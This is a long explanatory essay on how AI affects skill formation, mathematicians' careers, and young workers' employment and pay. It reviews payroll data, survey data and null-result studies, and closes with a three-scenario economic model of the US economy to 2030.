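AI can also make it harder to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who mostly asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those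 who let it write the code. Anthropic published the study and sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to have shaped the result.

The same thing may be happening in schools. FutureEd describes research on supervised mathematics placement tests, in which students answered about 80% of word problems correctly before ChatGPT appeared and about 60% afterward. Scores did not fall on graphing problems, which were harder to hand over to a chatbot. Since nobody assigned students to use AI, other changes in teaching could explain part of the decline.

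Skills that people already have may also weaken. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, and the centres did many more examinations in the later period, so fatigue may account for some of the drop.

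If the decline is real, it affects doctors as well as patients. A doctor who needs AI to notice what they once noticed alone has lost some excellence, one of the goods on Gheaus and Herzog's list, even if their job and salary haven't changed.

### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians are a useful test for this view because few of them chose the subject for the money, and because AI became good at their work so quickly. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report on a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results, rounded to whole numbers:

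| Subject of the question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% | 9% |
| Chance of getting a tenured job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Romero sees the figures as signs of a dying field, but cautions that respondents reported a change in likelihood, not a decision. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. Respondents volunteered for the survey, so worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer.

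It is also hard to tell how much of the gloom is about jobs and how much is about mathematics. Someone who expects to be turned down for a permanent post might lose enthusiasm even if the research were as interesting as ever. About 77% of respondents said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on, which suggests that they want to do mathematics as well as see it done, but they would also lose a publication.

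The survey shows that people can come to rely on a tool they dislike. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who use AI for research pay for it themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. It attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind colleagues who use the strongest models. Some respondents have stopped talking about unfinished work because someone else might get an AI to finish it first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. Each researcher has good reason to act this way, but their behavior weakens the community that made the work worth doing.

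More senior mathematicians are often more cheerful about AI. Baker (2026) has used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams, and in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". An established researcher already has the recognition that a graduate student is still trying to earn. But Baker also wants mathematicians to protect parts of their profession before AI destroys them. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future.

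In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, after about six weeks of work with Claude. DeepTech describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of computer code. A computer has checked every line, but mathematicians have not yet had time to understand why the proof works.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect this to become part of a mathematician's job. They want mathematicians to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, explaining and choosing among the results that AI produces. Universities would judge candidates on talks, discussions and oral exams as well as papers. If that worked, mathematicians would keep all four goods in a changed form, but someone would still have to pay as many people to understand mathematics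 as are now paid to discover it.

Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that mathematics is by definition something people do, so it can't flourish unless people have the chance to study and think about it. Aougab rejects the idea that the only aim is to produce true theorems, which would mean that a society ought to give its mathematics budget to whatever produces the most, and that could soon be machines. The argument is persuasive to anyone who already values mathematical understanding, but it is harder to extend to tax accounting, which clients pay for because they want the result.

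### Leaving before the job goes

SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 6 November 2026 about Americans who left established careers because they expected AI to hollow them out. One software engineer joined a city police department. He had not been laid off, but he said that AI had taken much of the thinking and the fun out of coding, and that corporate work no longer felt secure. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations after nearly a decade to study comparative literature. She described burnout and an industry that put quantity above quality. A former advertising producer now acts and works as a barista.

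Other journalists have found similar cases. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people who left offices for teaching, health care and the trades, sometimes making sacrifices to do so. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes technology workers who would rather retire than adapt to AI. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, so these accounts don't show how common such departures are.

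They do show that people can lose the goods of work while they still have the job and the pay. The software engineer is the clearest example, though he was leaving partly because he worried about security. The other two fit Danaher's view at least as well. Hsia and the former producer both left jobs in the media industries for something they seem to value more, and a basic income would help the producer, who has to make coffee to pay for it.

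## Whether displacement has begun: evidence from jobs and pay

People who leave an office career because they expect AI to take over much of its work are acting on a forecast, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check the early part of it. Payroll records and surveys show no widespread displacement, and nothing like the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei warned of. But they suggest that young people find it harder than before to get into occupations where AI can do most of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this difficulty is due to AI.

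### Six facts from payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Their main measure of exposure uses ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. Another uses records of what people ask Claude to do, including whether they hand over a whole task or work through it with the AI.

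Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the economists' sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. The economists conclude that AI has not caused widespread displacement.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 are very different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had grown as much as the others, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, or 19% fewer, which is the gap the economists report.

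The exposed occupations employed about 57% of young workers in 2022. For every 100 young workers at the start, the numbers work out roughly like this:

| Young workers in | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| All occupations | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Only about half of the 19% gap comes from lost jobs, and the rest comes from growth that didn't happen. Some of the gap may also come from people choosing different occupations. A graduate who becomes a physiotherapy assistant instead of a bookkeeper makes the exposed group smaller and the other group larger, and both changes widen the gap. Young workers as a whole had only 2% fewer jobs than in 2022, while every older age group had more, with the largest increase, 11%, among people aged 35 to 40.

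Experience seems to protect workers. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, much as it did in less exposed occupations. The gap for young workers has kept widening and, measured the same way, was 15% in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures also fell, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The declines in employment depend on how people use AI. Where they mostly hand it whole tasks, young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to that kind of use. Where they mostly use it as an aid, employment held steady or grew, especially for workers over 40. The sixth fact is that base pay has hardly responded.

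### Doubts about the payroll evidence

The economists describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. The summary they published with the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists several reasons for caution.

Employment in exposed occupations was already diverging from the rest before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has fallen about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which had faded by November 2022. The end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17, because it should not have kept reducing employment for three more years.

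Education matters more. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%. When the economists control for education, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrinks it from 19 points to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

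How to read the two estimates depends on why graduate occupations are doing badly. If pandemic schooling left young graduates less prepared, the lower estimate is closer to AI's effect. But generative AI is best at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The gap is also smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Its data ran only to 2024, so the comparison covers the change from 2022 to 2024 in the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, for the youngest workers:

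| Industries | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources agree about the industries where knowledge work is most common. They disagree about schools, hospitals and government, partly because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates in 2024. In judging whether AI is displacing knowledge workers, the agreement in the second row seems more important than the overall disagreement, although the survey's figure there has a wide margin of error (from −7 to −35 points). The comparison does not support applying the 19% gap to the whole economy. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some young people who would once have joined them may be working for small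 new companies instead.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and a general slump

Several other changes affected the US economy at about the time ChatGPT appeared. For example, the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. They think interest rates explain this timing better than AI does.

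Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 points. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise tend to be ones like construction, which have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, but the gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates probably still explain some of the decline. Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found in government records that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4% in exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of this to monetary policy.

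The gap stays almost the same when the Stanford economists leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. This suggests that the gap did not arise mainly because technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and then stopped.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person, and the jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can do. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When the Stanford economists applied nearly the same method to ADP's data, the link remained. They could not establish why the results differ, but pointed to differences in the data and in how junior workers are identified.

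The strongest alternative explanation to AI is a general hiring slump. Since 2022 US firms have hired and dismissed fewer people than usual. A slump of this kind hurts people looking for a first job but leaves those who already have one fairly secure, which is much the same pattern as in the payroll data. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) found that the fall in job openings of all kinds was the largest cause of young people's worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025. AI-related demand accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly for new graduates. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points out that summer hiring of teenagers also slowed sharply, in work that AI can't do.

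A slump could even produce a gap between exposed and other occupations, because exposed jobs more often require a degree. People enter those jobs at 22 or later, so a hiring freeze shuts out a larger share of the young workers in them. The Stanford economists answer that the same gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. The slump is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it is probably a large part of why young people in general are struggling.

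### Studies that find no effect

Most studies that use national surveys find no clear effect of AI on jobs. On 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University, which updates its analysis regularly, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the company's economists Massenkoff and McCrory, measured jobs' exposure to AI by what people actually use Claude for at work. They found that AI was doing only a fraction of the work it could in theory do, and they also found no clear effect on employment.

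The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment rose by similar amounts among young people with and without degrees, although graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI. On a scale where the average occupation scores 0, young graduates' jobs average 1.00 and those of young people without degrees average −0.61. If AI were behind the weak job market, unemployment should have risen more among graduates. The report also found that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023.

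In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might finally be common enough to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Discouraged graduates who stop searching are not counted as unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't looking. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase.

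Studying all graduates together may be misleading, however, because nursing and computer science graduates have very different exposure to AI. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure by the occupations its graduates usually entered before ChatGPT, then followed graduates' jobs and earnings in Census Bureau data. They found that for the most exposed majors, employment soon after graduation was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because graduates had moved into lower-paying sectors. In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) compares this to graduating into a major recession.

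These results and Fairlie and Wu's can both be right, because computer science graduates who take jobs in shops are not unemployed, and they are a small part of all graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's comparison has the same weakness. It would also miss an effect of AI on graduates if something else, such as the slowdown in hiring, hurt people without degrees by a similar amount.

### How much job loss the null results can rule out

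A study can find no effect because there is none or because its data are too imprecise to show one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) tried to work out which is true of studies of generative AI and jobs. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen ask whether the data could detect the largest loss these savings would justify, which would occur if employers cut employment by every hour saved.

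Suppose people in some occupation spend a tenth of their time using AI. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour of use, so this frees 3.6% of their time. If employers cut jobs in proportion, the occupation loses about 3.6% of its jobs compared with one that doesn't use AI. Meng and Chen recalculated the Yale comparison from the underlying survey and found that it can rule out only losses larger than about 3.9%. A similar study by Chandar can rule out only losses larger than about 4.5%, while cutting jobs in proportion to the time saved would mean a loss of 3.5%.

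So the null results are consistent both with AI having eliminated no jobs and with employers having turned all the time saved into job cuts. The margin in the Yale case is narrow, though, and Meng and Chen chose their method after they knew the employment results. They also had to assume that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure, which nobody has verified. Even with these limitations, "no clear effect" is a much weaker finding than it sounds.

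The small size of the savings also helps explain how the payroll data and the null results could both be right. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees, 100 of them aged 22 to 25, that saved 2% of its hours would need 20 fewer people. If it dismissed nobody and left 20 junior posts unfilled, its total staff would fall by 2%, which a national survey could easily miss, but its young workforce would fall by a fifth.

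The effect on the whole economy appears to have been small. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that if every job missing among the young workers most exposed to AI had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

### Missing hires and announced layoffs

White-collar employment as a whole is also well below its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the study's definition, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the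 economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers think that most of the missing workers never got hired. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, and it barely changed in other industries. They name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The end of a hiring boom could bring employment back to its old path, but it doesn't easily explain a fall to 1.5 million below it. But the path is a guess, since it assumes that 15 years of growth in office work would have continued unchanged without AI.

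The "rungs" in the title of the Burning Glass Institute's report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* are entry-level office jobs. Employers are changing these jobs as well as cutting them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to read 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge what share of the work in each posting could be sped up by AI. From late 2023, that share fell in the average posting. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer jobs with a high share of such work, and another 39% came from firms rewriting the same kinds of job to include fewer tasks that AI can do.

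This is a problem for nearly all the studies above, which give each occupation a fixed exposure score. If employers keep accountants but change what they do, a study that counts accountants will find no effect. The change could be good or bad for the accountants, depending on whether the firm gave AI the paperwork or the work that requires judgment.

Counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor guide by comparison, because they leave out people whom firms never hired. They may also include layoffs that had other causes, since a company cutting jobs because it lost customers would rather tell investors that it is using AI. Still, there is some evidence that AI leads to layoffs. The Stanford economists cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among degree holders in jobs exposed to AI.

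*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compares Danish workplaces that encourage staff to use AI chatbots with others, which most studies can't do. Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen note that the decline is no larger where employers encourage AI use. This is among the best evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't decisive, because a firm that doesn't use AI may still stop hiring trainees if it expects AI to do their work soon.

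### Pay

If AI were devaluing expert skills, pay should fall or grow more slowly even where jobs survive. So far that mostly hasn't happened, at least for people with salaries. In the ADP data, base pay has followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations at every age. Changes in who gets hired could hide an effect on pay, so the Stanford economists also looked at people who stayed with the same firm. Their real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for young and older workers alike. Young people's starting pay had no obvious connection with exposure.

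The figures cover base pay and leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are larger in the most exposed, high-income occupations than elsewhere. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so a fall in the value of a skill could take years to show up in pay. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, AI could also be raising pay in some exposed jobs and lowering it in others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

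Average pay has risen faster in industries exposed to AI than elsewhere. The Dallas Express' *The New AI Reality* reports, using Dallas Fed figures, that average weekly pay has grown by 7.5% across the United States since autumn 2022, by 8.5% in the most exposed industries and by 16.7% in computer systems design. Dallas Fed economist Davis argues that if AI were simply automating jobs, both pay and employment would fall, and thinks that employers now value experience more.

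That may be right, but average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose a software team has eight senior engineers on $150,000 and two juniors on $80,000, an average of $136,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 10% to $150,000, although nobody got a raise. This effect probably accounts for some of the rise in average pay in computer systems design, since young people are the ones missing from the industry.

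Studies that directly compare occupations disagree. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes a study of US administrative records in which more exposed industries gained jobs and pay relative to others, particularly for younger and more educated workers. Those job gains are nearly the opposite of the ADP result.

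Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth since 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use Claude heavily, while employment didn't change. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment company Apollo, think employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was no significant effect for top earners. If AI were devaluing expertise, the losses should appear among well-paid experts. The end of the unusually large raises that low-paid workers got just after the pandemic may explain part of this result.

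The fall in new graduates' earnings is better evidence of devaluation. It is consistent with the steady starting pay in ADP's records, because those records cover people who got jobs in exposed occupations, while the Census Bureau data cover everyone with an exposed degree, including those who ended up elsewhere. Even if the salary for a junior programmer stays the same, a programming degree loses part of its value when fewer graduates earn that salary.

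Falling prices should show up first in freelance work, because freelancers agree a new price for every job, while employers hesitate to cut salaries. Wang and colleagues review several studies of online freelance markets, which generally find that generative AI has reduced demand or earnings for work such as writing and translation. A client who can get an acceptable translation from a chatbot can drop a freelance translator without notice. Employees have more protection, so freelancers' losses may be an early sign of what will happen to salaried writers and translators. But these losses may overstate the effect on employees, because jobs posted online tend to be small and easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI to do than much of an employee's work.

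### What would separate AI from other causes

Comparing occupations can't settle whether AI is displacing workers, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would give better evidence, but the Stanford economists can't do this with ADP's data because the firms are anonymous. They compared states instead and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may well have more technology companies, whose hiring could have slowed for other reasons.

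Firm-level data are becoming easier to get. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, report that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40% two years earlier, and that AI is already changing which jobs firms advertise. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, argues that AI has reduced demand for positions in which it works more efficiently than people. But once most firms use AI, researchers learn less from a simple comparison of users with non-users, because the remaining non-users are likely to be unusual.

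Firms also choose when to adopt AI. A growing company may buy it to keep up with orders, and a company in trouble may buy it to cut costs, so their hiring would have differed even without AI. The Copilot study described earlier avoids this problem, so the drop in hiring it found is the strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring, though only for technical jobs at large firms.

Even a perfect comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would not fully capture changes made in anticipation of AI or job losses at competitors. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) explains that firms may change their hiring plans before they use AI, and that students may choose different subjects because of what they expect. A firm that stops hiring juniors in anticipation would count as a non-user, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. If firms with AI win customers from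 firms without it, they may keep all their staff while their competitors make the cuts. Meng and Chen suggest the simpler improvement of recording how many hours people in each occupation actually spend using AI.

Meng and Chen found that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in a similar way during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI, so the pattern in the payroll data is not unique to AI. A recovery in hiring should help show whether AI or a slump is the main cause this time. If firms start recruiting freely again and young accountants and programmers get jobs along with everyone else, it was probably the slump. If those two groups still can't get in, it will be hard to blame the slump.

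A new recession would make it harder to tell whether AI has begun to displace workers. Firms would cut junior hiring whether or not they used AI, and some would use the slowdown to reorganise around it. Researchers might have to wait for the recovery to see which jobs come back.

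## How far it could go by 2030: a model with three scenarios

AI's small effects on jobs so far may mean that it will remain a modest technology, or that the economy is at the start of a much larger change. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), Korinek and colleagues work out what each possibility, and one in between, would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. They call the scenarios modest, substantial and extreme, assign them no probabilities, and say they are not predictions. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so the conflict of interest behind Amodei's forecast applies here too. But the economists list every assumption, and readers can change the main ones in an online tool, so the paper is useful even to someone who doubts the extreme case.

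### Six assumptions

The paper uses the task model and divides workers into two groups. AI can affect the tasks of knowledge workers, in the paper's broad sense (62.4% of US employment), but not those of everyone else, such as electricians, cooks and care assistants. Six main assumptions then separate the scenarios:

| Assumption | Recent estimate | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
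|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of job search outside one's own field (1 = as good as inside it) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

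Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does or helps with. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 40% of that work, so the share is 12%. It is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, compared with 1.4% in mid-2026.

The fourth and fifth rows determine how much of this work people lose. In the modest scenario, AI does 2% of the economy's work alone and new tasks replace half of that, so people lose 1%. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27% alone and new tasks replace none of it. People use AI for 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but they lose 27 times as much. Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from how firms use AI, not from what it can do.

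Some of these numbers have better evidence than others. The 14% comes from records of what people use Claude for at work. The 10% is a judgment, based on the 18% of US firms that used AI in late 2025 and the fact that they used it for only some of their work. New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and replaced about half of them from 1987 to 2017, so the extreme scenario's assumption that they replace none has no precedent in those years. The values for job search are also partly guesses, because AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure how they fare.

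Small changes to these inputs can change a forecast greatly. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula but reached very different conclusions because they used different inputs. Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate close to their modest scenario and Aghion and Bunel's close to their substantial one.

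### What the scenarios look like in 2030

Output and pay in this table are relative to the same economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' pay | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
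| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com era, and the labour share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Yet unemployment would stay low by historical standards, and the average knowledge worker would earn about as much as they would have without AI.

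In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, and overall unemployment is higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. The economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same, because their share of output is 45% instead of 60%. All of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Knowledge workers' combined pay falls by 31%, and other workers gain nearly the same amount in dollars. Making up the knowledge workers' loss would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has responded to technological change with transfers on that scale.

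These results depend on how readily investors supply more capital, which also decides whether owners or workers gain from new machines. The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital than an economy without AI. If investors responded to higher returns only a third as strongly as the economists assume, average pay would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, average pay would be 30.1% higher.

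In one variant that mixes the scenarios' assumptions, AI advances and spreads as in the substantial scenario, but firms automate as heavily as in the extreme one, and displaced workers find it just as hard to change occupation. No new tasks appear, and capital is scarce. Output rises by 7.2%, but total pay falls, and compensating knowledge workers would take 84% of the gain. This may be the worst combination for knowledge workers' chances of being compensated, even though AI is far less powerful than in the extreme scenario.

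### A software engineer changes occupation

In the extreme scenario, AI takes over more and more of the programming at a large company, so the company needs fewer software engineers at their current pay. It could keep them all if pay fell far enough, but salaries adjust slowly. In the model, half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year.

The company first stops replacing people who leave. In normal times about 0.63% of knowledge workers leave their jobs each month, or 7% to 8% a year. As other companies stop hiring too, fewer people choose to leave, and the company starts laying people off, including the engineer.

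Other office employers have few openings. Building firms have more, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that if AI speeds up designs and permits, developers can start more projects. But the engineer has never wired a house, and searching outside one's own field is less effective. In normal times, a month of it is about as effective as five days of searching by someone who already works in the field. In the extreme scenario, it is only as effective as little more than one day. By the conversion Korinek and colleagues use for their survey, that drop corresponds to about 13 months of searching instead of the usual three.

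The model becomes much too optimistic once an electrical contractor hires the engineer. In the model, all workers start on the same wage. If that wage would have been $100 a day without AI, the engineer's old colleagues now earn $88.50, while the engineer earns $133.60 from the first day. In reality the engineer would probably start as an apprentice. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10% to 20% less, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation.

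The engineer's prospects also depend heavily on how fast salaries adjust. Economists don't agree on the speed, so Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with other values. If pay adjusts at once, knowledge workers earn 42.2% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If pay moves only a tenth of the way to its new level each year, they earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% are unemployed. The payroll evidence so far looks more like the second case, since base pay has held steady while firms hire fewer young people. If that continues, AI will hurt knowledge workers through reduced hiring and layoffs before it lowers their salaries.

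### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues call their model a "stark simplification", and most of what they leave out would make the extreme scenario worse for workers.

The economists assume that robots do not improve quickly. Better robots would raise output, but they would also compete with electricians and cooks. The 33.6% rise in other workers' pay would then be smaller, and displaced knowledge workers would have fewer jobs to move into. This assumption matters more over longer periods, which is largely why the economists stop at 2030.

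The scenarios also contain no recessions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates output from what the economy can produce and does not account for whether people can afford to buy it. If laid-off engineers stop eating out, waiters lose work too. Including this effect would raise unemployment and lower output, particularly in the extreme scenario. The model also leaves out the extra spending from building data centres, which should support jobs while construction lasts.

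The model gives all knowledge workers the same wage, so it ignores skill and seniority. Pay that is 0.3% lower on average could mean that senior lawyers gain while beginners lose, as Autor and Thompson's theory would predict. It is unclear whether including these differences would change the average, but it would make the losses much less even. The model also ignores lost tenure by moving the engineer straight to full pay in a new trade, so it understates what displacement costs people.

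Other omissions make the scenarios look too dramatic. In the model, every displaced worker keeps searching, but some real workers would give up. Measured unemployment might therefore be lower than 17.9% even with just as many people out of work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that the scenarios also ignore political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres, which could slow AI down.

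Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model rules out most ways they could grow because it sets the demand elasticity of each task at 0.5. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If demand responded more strongly to lower prices, knowledge workers would keep more of their jobs in all three scenarios, at least where AI helps them instead of replacing them.

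Reviewers also argued that the model understates how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still needs physical work and most of its benefits take decades to arrive. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that AI-driven surges in growth occur more easily than expected in another model, Epoch AI's GATE.

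### What Americans expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 with the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also asked how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker displaced by AI would take to find a job in a new occupation.

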